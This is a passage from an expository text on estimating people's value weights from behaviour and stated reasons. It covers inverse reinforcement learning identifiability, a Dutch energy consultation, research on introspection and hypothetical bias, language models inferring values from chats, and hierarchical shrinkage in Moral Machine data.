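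Several features of this task make the weights easy to find. The values conflict, so firefighters with different priorities behave differently. On average, the firefighter who cared only about professionalism scored 0.63 higher on that value and 0.60 lower on proximity than the one who cared only about proximity. The firefighters also chose with some randomness, as the maximum-entropy formula assumes, and their exact probabilities indicate how close each decision was. With seven actions in each of 1,200 states, a policy contains 7,200 independent probabilities, which the loop uses to estimate only two weights.

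### The road network

The Shanghai road network has 714 road segments, and its drivers care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated ten sets of weights. In every run, the learned policy matched the driver's behaviour perfectly, with no difference at all in visit counts, but several of the weights were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
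|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |

The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability and gives efficiency twice the weight of comfort. According to the estimate, this driver cares somewhat about sustainability and weights efficiency and comfort almost equally. An official who relied on the estimate would expect the driver to give up a third of a unit of efficiency for one unit of sustainability, but the driver wouldn't give up any.

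Wrong weights can reproduce every route because the network offers a limited number of routes. In the earlier example with five trips, any efficiency weight between 0.60 and 0.70 led to the same choices. With three values, the weights that produce the same routes form a region, and the loop can stop anywhere inside it.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to the correlation between values. A residential street uses 1.7 times as much fuel as a primary road of the same length and takes 4.7 times as long, so drivers avoid it whether they care about fuel or time. The loop can therefore shift weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing any route. The two values sometimes conflict, as on a tertiary road, which uses about 40% less fuel than a primary road but takes 3.5 times as long. A driver's routes show how the driver weighs the two values only if the network offers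 such a choice and the totals are close.

The drivers' consistency probably makes their weights even harder to estimate. They always take the best route, whereas the firefighters sometimes take actions other than the best one. If the drivers also chose with some noise, a small change in their weights would slightly change how often they took each route, and with enough trips a researcher could detect the difference.

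The last column of the table shows how errors in the estimated weights affect comparisons between routes. The estimate for the top driver gets one in 20 random comparisons wrong. The driver would never take most of these routes, so the errors would matter mainly if a road opened or closed.

### From simulated agents to people

These tests show that the loop works when its assumptions are true. The simulated agents added up weighted scores and had no goals apart from the listed values. The researchers also gave the loop each agent's complete policy, so it could use exact visit counts instead of estimating them from a sample of behaviour.

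With real people, sampling error would be a serious problem. Firefighters with weights of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) differ by only about 0.11 in their average professionalism score. Averages over 1,000 simulated incidents had a standard deviation of about 0.03, but few real firefighters see that many comparable fires. With 40 incidents, the standard deviation would be about 0.15, which is larger than the difference between the two firefighters.

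Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conjecture that sequences of real behaviour will be relatively easy to collect, but they have not yet tested the method on any. They have applied a similar framework to real data on single choices.

Economists have studied real sequences with related models for decades. John Rust (1987) analysed the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and chose each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust modelled this as a Markov decision process and estimated how Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against the rising cost of running an old one. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) cites this study as part of a large economic literature on inferring what agents maximize. Rust's study shows that one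 person's decisions at work can be informative, but maintenance costs are easier to score than professionalism or fairness. Rust also had to set the discount factor himself because the data provided little information about it.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows how every action scores on every value. If the scores are unknown as well as the weights, each action in each state can have any reward, and far more sets of rewards fit the same behaviour.

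Cao and colleagues measure this ambiguity for agents who follow the maximum-entropy formula. Suppose a researcher knows an agent's exact policy, its discount factor, the amount of noise and the transition probabilities T(s′|s, a). For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy, where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The number v(s) is how well the agent expects to do from state s onwards. Behaviour depends on the sum of the immediate reward and these expectations, and it doesn't show how the sum divides between them.

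Counting unknowns and constraints gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n numbers free. In the firefighter task, a researcher without any scores would have 8,400 unknown rewards and 7,200 known independent probabilities, so 1,200 numbers would remain free.

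Part of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision if the process never ends or always lasts equally long. On a road network it can change decisions, because a bonus for each segment favours routes with more segments. A reward that is the same everywhere is compatible with any behaviour if the agent picks freely among equally good actions. Under the maximum-entropy formula, however, it implies random behaviour, which the data can contradict.

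Potential-based shaping moves rewards between the present and the future. It takes a function Φ that assigns a number to each state and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the driver doesn't discount future rewards, and Φ is 1 at the ramp and 0 everywhere else. The reward for driving to the ramp rises from −2.4 to −1.4, and the reward for the highway falls from −3.0 to −4.0. The total for route 2 is still −5.4. We therefore can't tell from the driver's trips how much of the dislike of route 2 comes from the approach road and how much from the highway.

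Uncertain outcomes create another ambiguity, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls S′-redistribution. Suppose evacuating a floor ends in a rescue 80% of the time and in an injury 20% of the time. A firefighter who assigns a value of 1 to a rescue and −1 to an injury has an expected value of 0.6 for the evacuation. So does a firefighter who assigns 0.75 to a rescue and 0 to an injury. They act identically until the risk changes. If injuries become as likely as rescues, the expected value falls to 0 for the first firefighter and 0.375 for the second, and only the second may still go in.

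Observed actions cannot constrain the rewards for events that cannot happen. If a bridge is closed throughout the study, drivers will take the same routes whether they love or hate it. If the bridge is open and a driver avoids it, that choice limits how attractive the bridge can be to her.

### How known scores reduce the ambiguity

Fixing the scores in advance removes most of these alternatives. For example, no weights on time and fuel can produce the shaped rewards of −1.4 for the approach road and −4.0 for the highway while leaving the city stretches unchanged. Known scores also make it possible to predict choices in situations nobody has encountered. A researcher who has estimated a driver's weights and knows how much time and fuel the closed bridge would take can predict whether the driver would use it, assuming the driver's weights are the same there.

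But a listed value can behave like shaping. Suppose the modeller adds a value called progress, which scores each stretch by how many kilometres closer it brings the driver to work. If work is ten kilometres from home, every route scores 10 in total. A driver with a large weight on progress takes the same routes as one with a weight of zero, so the modeller cannot tell them apart from completed trips, however many there are.

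Rolland and colleagues give an exact test of whether behaviour identifies the weights when a researcher observes two agents with the same weights. They illustrate it with a model of a firm that decides each year how much to invest. The firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, its remaining capital and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The behaviour of firms in two environments did not identify the reward when the researchers allowed it to take any form, but they recovered the weights exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of these three quantities.

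This is encouraging for estimating value systems, which also starts from a short list of values. But the scores then have to come from another source, such as experts' comparisons, rather than from the agent's behaviour.

### Observing more than one agent or environment

Cao and colleagues show that observing a second agent with the same reward can often resolve the ambiguity, even when the scores are unknown. The two agents must differ in their patience or in what their actions lead to.

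Differences in patience help identify rewards because they change how much future rewards count relative to present ones. Suppose we add 0.9 to the reward for driving to the ramp and subtract 1 from the reward for the highway. A driver with a discount factor of 0.9 makes the same choice as before, because at home the later loss counts for only 0.9. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 counts that loss as 0.5, so the same change makes the highway route more attractive by 0.4. If the researcher sees both drivers, at most one of the two sets of rewards, original or changed, can fit.

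A change in the surroundings can have the same effect. Suppose neither driver discounts, and roadworks send half of the drivers who head for the ramp into the city centre instead. If a shaped reward adds 1 for heading to the ramp and subtracts 1 for taking the highway, the two no longer cancel for diverted drivers, who get the bonus without the penalty.

Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test that a computer can run. Each agent's policy leaves one free number per state, so two agents leave 2n for n states. Both agents have the same reward, so the formula of Cao and colleagues must give the same result for both. That yields one linear equation for each action in each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, meaning that exactly 2n − 1 of them are independent. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five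 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The test also succeeded on a grid of 100 squares, both when the agents' moves went astray at different rates and when the agents differed only in patience.

These results assume that the reward depends on the current state and the action, not on the next state. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential-based shaping changes no choices in any environment with the same discount factor, so observing choices under new roads or new risks cannot reveal the shaping. In the roadworks example, a diverted driver would then never get the bonus for reaching the ramp.

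Small differences between environments are also of little use in practice. Researchers must estimate the transition probabilities, and a tiny error in these estimates can make two nearly identical environments appear to supply independent information. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a stricter version of their test, which counts the reward as identifiable only if the evidence is strong compared with the estimation error.

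### Things the agent cannot influence

We cannot identify rewards for what Rolland and colleagues call exogenous variables, which change independently of anything the agent does, however many agents we observe. A driver may hate rain, but it falls whichever road she takes, so her dislike of it doesn't affect her route. Her route may still show that she drives more cautiously in the rain. Stock markets, customer demand and the weather are all exogenous, so full identification is unrealistic in many everyday settings.

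Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires less information than identifying the reward uniquely. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards learned in two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third exactly when observing an agent in the third would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around, with each agent facing a different mix of winds. Agents beyond the fourth added no information, and the reward remained ambiguous. But the recovered reward led to the best policy under a mix of winds that none of the agents had faced.

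The driver's dislike of rain is irrelevant to a route planner, but it matters to an official who wants to know whether covered cycle paths would make people better off.

### One person or several

When the agents are people, the hardest condition to meet may be that they have the same reward. A patient driver and an impatient one may well have different values too. A researcher who assumes they share a reward may attribute a difference in values to the difference in patience, or find no reward that fits them both.

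A researcher can avoid this by following one person through changing conditions, which Rolland and colleagues suggest as an alternative to observing several experts. Observing how a driver responds to roadworks, fuel prices and a new bus lane is close to observing her in several environments, as long as her values stay the same and she adapts fully to each change.

A deadline can also supply the variation. Cao and colleagues show that when an agent has a fixed number of steps left, its policy changes as the end approaches because it has fewer future rewards to consider. At the last step, its choice reflects only the immediate reward and the value of the final state. If the researcher knows that value, and the agent can reach every state and act in sufficiently varied ways, the researcher can use the changes in policy to identify the reward up to a constant. This requires many observations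 of the same task from start to finish, since a single run shows each stage only once.

All these results assume that the researcher knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, including its patience and the amount of noise in its choices. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this idealized model. Their results extend to a broader family of noise models but leave open whether any of those models describes real behaviour better.

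## Combining observed choices with what people say

When someone's actions fit several value systems, a researcher can ask for their reasons. If the reasons don't fit the actions, the researcher has to decide which to trust. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues studied this problem in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022), using data from a Dutch consultation on energy policy, and Liscio and colleagues later extended the work.

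### An energy consultation

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online consultation for the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each divided 100 points among six energy policies, and 876 explained at least one allocation in writing. Four annotators marked the values mentioned in these 3,229 explanations. The study uses the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

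To get from points to values, the researchers built a table that shows which values are relevant to which policies. A value gets a 1 for a policy if at least 20 explanations of support for that policy mentioned it, and a 0 otherwise. This is a simple grounding function, based on what all the participants wrote. Suppose a resident called Femke divides her points as in the first row:

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major supplier | Value score |
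|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femke's points | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

For each value, the choice-only method adds up the points Femke gave to the policies for which that value is relevant. Nature and landscape, for example, gets 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70. Ranked by these totals, cost-effectiveness comes first, followed by cooperation, nature, leadership and self-determination.

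### Why cost-effectiveness always came first

Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it scores 100 however Femke divides her points. No other value can score more than 100, so the method ranks cost-effectiveness first or tied for first for every participant.

The table restricts the other positions too. Cooperation has a 1 wherever leadership does, and another for becoming a major supplier, so leadership can never score higher than cooperation. A resident who cares most about leadership therefore cannot show it with points. Self-determination can never score higher than nature for the same reason. Of the 120 possible rankings of five values without ties, the choice-only method can produce only five.

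Small changes to the table can also change a person's scores. Seventeen explanations mentioned cooperation as a reason for building a few large sites, three short of the 20 required for a 1 in the table. Lowering the threshold to 17 would add that 1 and raise Femke's score for cooperation from 80 to 100, tying it with cost-effectiveness. The table that Siebert and colleagues printed in 2022 does contain the extra 1.

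### How reasons overrule the table

The simplest way to use the explanations is to ignore the points and count how often a participant mentions each value. Liscio and colleagues compare this reasons-only method with three rules that combine the explanations with the points. They base the rules on Scheffler's idea that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide.

The first rule uses a resident's reasons to break ties. If she divides her points as (30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0), leadership and cooperation both score 80. If she mentions cooperation in any of her reasons and never mentions leadership, cooperation ranks higher. If she mentions both or neither, the tie remains.

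The second rule gives a person's stated reasons priority over their choices. Suppose Femke explains her support for a few large sites and for becoming a major supplier, and mentions only nature both times. The choice-only method ranked cost-effectiveness and cooperation above nature, although she mentioned neither. The second rule treats those two values as irrelevant to her for these two policies and changes their 1s to 0s. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation both drop to 60, so nature comes first with 70.

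The third rule deals with conflicting reasons. Suppose instead that Femke supports the municipality's plan because of leadership and the residents' plan because of self-determination. In the table, both values count for both plans, so her first reason suggests that leadership matters more to her and her second suggests the opposite. Under the rule, each value counts only for the plan she used it to defend. Leadership then falls from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20.

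The combined method applies the third rule, then the second, then the first. On average, it removes about five of the table's 21 ones per person. None of the rules adds a 1, so if Femke supported energy storage because she thought it would encourage cooperation, her points for storage would still not count towards cooperation.

### Testing the methods

Two evaluators who were familiar with the consultation read participants' points and explanations. They then judged which of two values a participant ranked higher, or whether the participant ranked them equally. They made 1,047 judgements, including 281 in which they said they did not know. They agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons that both of them judged, or 45%. Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

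The combined method matched the 122 agreed judgements 2.64 times as often as the choice-only method. Siebert and colleagues had reported a ratio of 3.31 for the same judgements, so the size of the advantage depends on details of the method. The ratio is also a poor measure of accuracy. The combined method can have matched at most all of the judgements, so the choice-only method matched at most 38% of them. The researchers selected pairs on which the methods disagreed, which makes the difference look larger than it would be over all pairs.

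The reasons-only method did about as well as the combined one, so the study gives good grounds for asking people to explain their choices, but little evidence that the points add anything to those explanations.

Participants' choices and stated reasons often implied different rankings of their values. Liscio and colleagues measured the distance between each participant's choice-only and reasons-only rankings by adding 2 for every pair of values in opposite order and 1 for every pair tied in only one ranking. With five values, the maximum distance is 20, and two unrelated rankings without ties would be 10 apart on average. The participants' two rankings were 8.0 apart on average.

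A computer could use such conflicts to decide whom to ask for clarification. Liscio and colleagues trained a Dutch language model to recognise values in the explanations, and simulated a process in which it repeatedly asked the participants whose choices and explanations conflicted most whether it had interpreted them correctly. This was not clearly better than asking participants at random. One likely reason is that people who write little mention few values, so their reasons-only rankings are full of ties and differ greatly from their choice-only rankings. The process therefore selects these people first, but they provide few explanations for the model to learn from.

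### Is the test fair?

The evaluators read the explanations, so they had information that the choice-only method lacked. They probably also interpreted the explanations the same way the combined method does. If a resident writes that the landscape must stay open but is really worried about the price of her house, the evaluators and the combined method will both wrongly conclude that nature ranks high for her, and the test will count their agreement as a success.

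The test therefore shows that the method can partly reproduce an informed reader's conclusions, which is useful to an official who cannot read 3,229 explanations. But it doesn't show that those conclusions are right. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that asking the participants would be the most effective check. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* already uses the estimates to group the residents, so any errors carry over into the groups.

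Some explanations may also just repeat the policy's description. For example, a resident who writes that the municipality should take charge may have told us which policy she likes, but not why. Of 458 mentions of leadership, 349 were in support of the policy under which "the municipality takes the lead". Of 391 mentions of self-determination, 305 were in support of residents doing it themselves.

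### Can people report their reasons?

Psychologists have a more basic objection: people often don't know why they chose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

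Nisbett and Wilson argue that people work out their reasons from common ideas about what makes someone like a thing. They found that people who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as its participants. This is a problem for the Dutch test, since evaluators could agree with a participant's stated reasons just because they share the participant's ideas about what a good reason would be.

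Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) studied choice blindness in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing features that the face they had chosen lacked.

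Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) repeated the trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They reversed two of each person's answers on a survey, and 69% of people failed to notice at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many of the experiments ask participants for something they can't know, because a participant who sees only one version of a situation can't tell how she would have behaved in another. The stockings also gave shoppers no real reason to prefer any pair, whereas energy policies differ in ways that people may have thought about for years.

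In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are thinking while they do a task, but are less reliable when they explain their thinking afterwards. The Dutch participants wrote their explanations after dividing their points, so asking them to think aloud as they divided them would have given better evidence.

Recognising one's own priorities may also be easier than describing them. *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed studies that compared the weights people said they used with weights estimated from their judgements. People overestimated the weight they gave minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. But *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research* (Reilly and Doherty, 1989)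 reported that many students could pick out their own estimated weights when shown those of many people. A researcher might therefore learn more by showing Femke two rankings and asking which is hers than by counting the values she mentions.

How much rationalisation matters depends on what the estimate is for. A resident who supports offshore wind farms because of her house price, but defends them by appealing to nature, may still regard nature as a good reason for a policy. On Scheffler's account, that view is some evidence that she values nature, but it is poor evidence of how she would vote on a plan that protects nature and lowers house prices. Offering her such a choice would be a good way to check her explanation.

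### Pooling hypothetical and real choices

Femke's points were closer to statements than to observed choices, because she didn't have to pay for the policies she supported. Economists have studied how to combine such answers with real decisions. The two sources make up for each other's weaknesses, since real choices have consequences and invented options can be designed to separate the values.

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of Switching Models from Revealed Preferences and Stated Intentions*, proposed estimating one set of weights from both sources while letting the amount of noise differ. In a logit version with two options, let d be the lead of one option's weighted total over the other's. The probability of choosing it is

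1/(1 + e^(−d)) in real choices and 1/(1 + e^(−μd)) in the survey.

The relative scale parameter μ is above 1 if people answer the survey more consistently than they choose in real life, and below 1 if they answer less consistently. The researcher estimates μ together with the weights.

The driver choosing between the city route and the highway shows why combining observed choices with survey answers helps. If the researcher knows only that the driver takes the highway on 55% of trips, the weights on efficiency (e) and sustainability (s) can be any that satisfy 0.8s − 0.3e = 0.2. The same driver's answers to a survey about invented routes imply weights of 3 and 1.5. These are μe and μs, so e is twice s. Substituting e = 2s into the equation from the real trips gives s = 1, e = 2 and μ = 1.5. The real trips are needed because the survey alone doesn't give the scale required to predict real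 behaviour.

This works only if the driver has the same priorities in both settings. *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, 1993) describes how to test this. The researcher fits a model to each source separately and checks whether the separate models fit much better than the pooled one. If real choices give weights of (2, 1) and the survey gives (3, 3), no value of μ can turn one into the other, and pooling would hide the difference in priorities. But the test requires enough variety in the real choices to estimate the weights from them alone. The researcher cannot test the assumption in the example with a single pair of routes.

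### Hypothetical bias

People often say they would pay more for something than they actually will, which economists call hypothetical bias. In *Homegrown Values and Hypothetical Surveys* (1995), Ronald Cummings, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström offered people an electric juicer at a fixed price. When the question was hypothetical, 41% said they would buy it, compared with 11% when saying yes meant paying.

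Estimates of the average size of the bias vary. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) used 28 studies and found that the ratio of hypothetical to real values had a mean of 2.6 but a median of only 1.35. A few very large ratios pull up the mean, so the median is a better guide to a typical study.

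If a driver overstates what she would pay for every value by the same factor, a survey will mismeasure her weight on money but still correctly measure how she weighs sustainability against comfort. But the size of the bias may differ between values. In *Self-Image and Valuation of Moral Goods*, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter (2012) found a larger gap between stated and actual payments for a moral good than for an ordinary one, and attributed it to people's wish to see themselves as good. If the driver's answers are biased in this way, the survey will overstate her weight on sustainability relative to comfort.

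The scale parameter cannot correct this, because it multiplies all the weights by the same number. A researcher could give sustainability a different weight in the survey, but would then need real choices to estimate the true weight. Researchers often run surveys because they lack such choices.

Giving answers real consequences can reduce the bias, and the Dutch lockdown survey did this by telling respondents that policy-makers would see the results. Researchers can also check whether answers are consistent with one another. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) draws on a survey in which American households voted on taxes to improve water quality, measured in six levels from natural (1) to extremely degraded (6). One policy raised all areas to at least level 2, and another raised them to at least level 3. The first achieves everything the second does and more, so anyone who wants cleaner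 water should be willing to pay at least as much for it. However, someone who states three times what they would really pay for each policy would still pass this check.

### Reading values from conversations

The Dutch study relied on people to find the values in the explanations. Language models can now do much of this work, and can also look for values in text that wasn't written as an explanation.

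Recognising which values a text expresses is the easier task. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared a language model with human annotators on 4,503 social media posts. The model's ratings of how strongly posts expressed independence of thought were, on average, as close to the other annotators' consensus as an individual annotator's were, and it made fewer large errors. But consensus is not always the right standard. *Whose Values?* (2025) criticises research in this area for assuming that each text has one correct label, and the two evaluators in the Dutch study agreed less than half the time.

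Inferring a person's priorities from what they write is harder. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat casually with a chatbot over several weeks, sending an average of about 160 messages each. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. On the six-point scale, its predictions matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing, and were within one point 63.6% of the time. The model's value scores and people's own had a rank correlation of about .58.

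These figures partly reflect what most people have in common. For independence of thought, the model came within one point 75% of the time, but its weighted kappa was .01, so it was almost no better than chance at telling who valued independence more. Its weighted kappa was highest for humility (.48) and achievement (.41).

Many of the errors arose because participants had not mentioned a value. One participant rated the security of society at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. People rarely discuss everything they care about with a chatbot, and they may not mention a value because nothing threatens it. The model also inferred too much from small details, such as when it cited one participant's cheap kebab as evidence that he did not care about wealth.

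When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of either, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers. The other five preferred the model's, some because they had misread questions or avoided the ends of the scale. But a participant's approval is not always independent evidence, because the model's explanations could persuade them. The man who had rated security at 5 began to doubt his answer after reading why the model had given it a 2.

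Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, reduced the problem of silence by letting the model output "no data" for a value. They analysed 79 chat logs from 18 people and estimated each person's values separately for each relationship, such as with a parent or an academic advisor. Using these estimates, a computer matched new conversations to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance.

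Before participants saw any results, Koo and colleagues asked them in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. Their non-neutral answers agreed with the model 71.2% of the time. This is encouraging, but the questions covered only the largest differences the model had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones may be lower.

Their results also cast doubt on inferring one value system from someone's messages. A student may sound ambitious with her advisor because they talk about her thesis, not because achievement matters more to her in that setting. An estimate based only on those messages would rank achievement too high for her life as a whole.

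A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from the choices it has seen. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) gives models examples in which a user always prefers options that combine a certain value with a superficial feature, such as harm avoidance with formal language. It then separates the two and asks the models to predict which one the user will choose. The nine models tested predicted the value only about 30% of the time. The examples fit both explanations equally well, so this result shows which one the models tend to assume. Even a short reason from the user could show which explanation is correct.

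Most of this research uses people's own answers as the standard. *Value Portrait* (2025) defends questionnaire scores as one of the most practical measures available, but accepts that people may lack self-awareness or want to look good. *EAVIT* (2025) suggests that text could reveal what questionnaires miss, since a selfish person is unlikely to admit to not caring about others but may show it online. Scoring a model by its agreement with questionnaires cannot confirm this, because every such discovery would count as an error. Researchers could instead test whether values inferred from someone's messages predict their later choices better than a questionnaire does.

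## Estimating one person's values from few answers

Researchers can rarely ask one person hundreds of questions, and after only a dozen, chance can affect the estimate as much as the person's values do. They can make the estimate more reliable by also using other people's answers or by choosing questions that reveal more.

### What twelve answers can show

Suppose a driver with weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability answers twelve questions like trip 2, in which the faster route leads by 0.5 on efficiency and the cleaner route by 0.5 on sustainability. Under the logit model, the driver picks the faster route 62% of the time. But about one in eight such drivers will pick the cleaner route more often by chance, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that sustainability has the larger weight. Another 16% will split their answers evenly.

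Estimates of the difference between the weights are even less reliable. The true difference is 1, but the estimate is 2.2 if the driver picks the faster route nine times out of twelve and 0 if the driver picks it six times. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many questions. Each extra value also adds another weight to estimate from the same answers.

Even long surveys can give unstable weights. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants made 60 choices a day for ten days about who should receive a donated kidney. Many participants' estimated weights varied significantly from day to day. Six of the comparisons appeared every day, and on some of these, participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. Some of the variation may come from participants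 changing their minds rather than from sampling error.

### Borrowing from other people

A hierarchical model assumes that people's weights follow a population distribution, usually a bell curve. Fitting the model estimates that distribution and each person's weights together. Everyone's answers help show what is typical and how much people differ, making it easier to interpret each person's few answers.

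According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), a person's estimate is then approximately a weighted average of what their own answers suggest and the population mean. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean shrinkage. For a single weight,

estimate = b × (own estimate) + (1 − b) × (group mean), with b = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true weights in the group and σ is the standard error of the person's own estimate.

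Suppose drivers' weights on efficiency and sustainability sum to one, and the weight on efficiency has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Clara's own answers suggest a weight of 0.8. How far the model moves her towards 0.5 depends on how many questions she has answered:

| Clara's answers | Standard error | Share b of her own estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.56 |
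| 48 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 192 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.74 |

The pull also depends on how much people differ. If the standard deviation in the group were 0.2, twelve answers would be enough to give Clara an estimate of 0.65. The computer must also estimate this spread, starting from an assumption the researcher supplies. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) warns that a tighter assumption pulls individuals more strongly towards the mean.

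On average, shrinkage helps a great deal. In this example, it reduces the typical error after twelve answers from 0.20 to 0.09.

### Whom shrinkage misrepresents

Clara's true weight may be 0.8, in which case an estimate of 0.56 makes her look much more ordinary than she is. With twelve answers each, shrinkage increases the expected error only for drivers whose true weight is more than about 0.24 from the mean. These are the drivers with the most unusual priorities, about one in 70 if the weights follow a bell curve.

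Pulling estimates toward the population mean can harm more people if the population does not follow a bell curve. Suppose 90% of drivers have an efficiency weight of 0.47 and 10% have a weight of 0.77. The mean is still 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.09. After twelve answers each, the estimates for drivers in the minority average about 0.55. A researcher could easily detect the higher weight from the 1,200 answers of a hundred such drivers, but only if the researcher knew to analyse them separately.

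Shrunken estimates also make people look more alike than they are. In Clara's group, the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.10, but the shrunken estimates' is only about 0.04. Without shrinkage, random error would raise the estimates' standard deviation to 0.22. An official who wants to know how many drivers put efficiency far ahead should therefore use the estimated population distribution instead of counting individual estimates.

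### The Moral Machine

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies a hierarchical model to data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The model describes outcomes by 18 features, such as how many of the people spared are old or are doctors, and estimates a weight for each feature. A typical session has 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes, so it provides fewer answers than there are weights.

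They took the first 13 answers of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. For groups of 4 to 128 people, they fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights on the original characters, shared by everyone
- one set of weights on the features, shared by everyone
- separate weights for each person, estimated without using anyone else's answers

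Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't report the numbers. The hierarchical model's predictions kept improving as the group grew, although each person still gave only eight answers. In a group of 128, that model can use 1,024 answers to estimate what is typical. The model with separate weights did not improve, because it estimates each person's weights from that person's answers alone.

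The model also learns which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. This reduces the number of questions needed, but the estimate will be wrong for someone who breaks the pattern, unless they answer questions about both.

The features are not values in the usual sense, since a weight on doctors doesn't show whether a person spares them because they save lives or because she respects their status. Response times do provide some independent support for the model. In data from 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas that were close according to the model, even though the researchers had not used response times to fit it.

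### Sorting people into groups

Clustering is another way to borrow information. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for a few value systems and assign each person to one of them. Everyone shares the same scores, so the groups differ only in their weights. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the value system that contradicts the fewest of that person's choices.
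2. It adjusts each group's weights and the shared scores to fit the choices better, while giving priority to scores that match people's comparisons on single values.

Occasionally it also adds or removes a group at random, because the two steps can get stuck on a poor solution.

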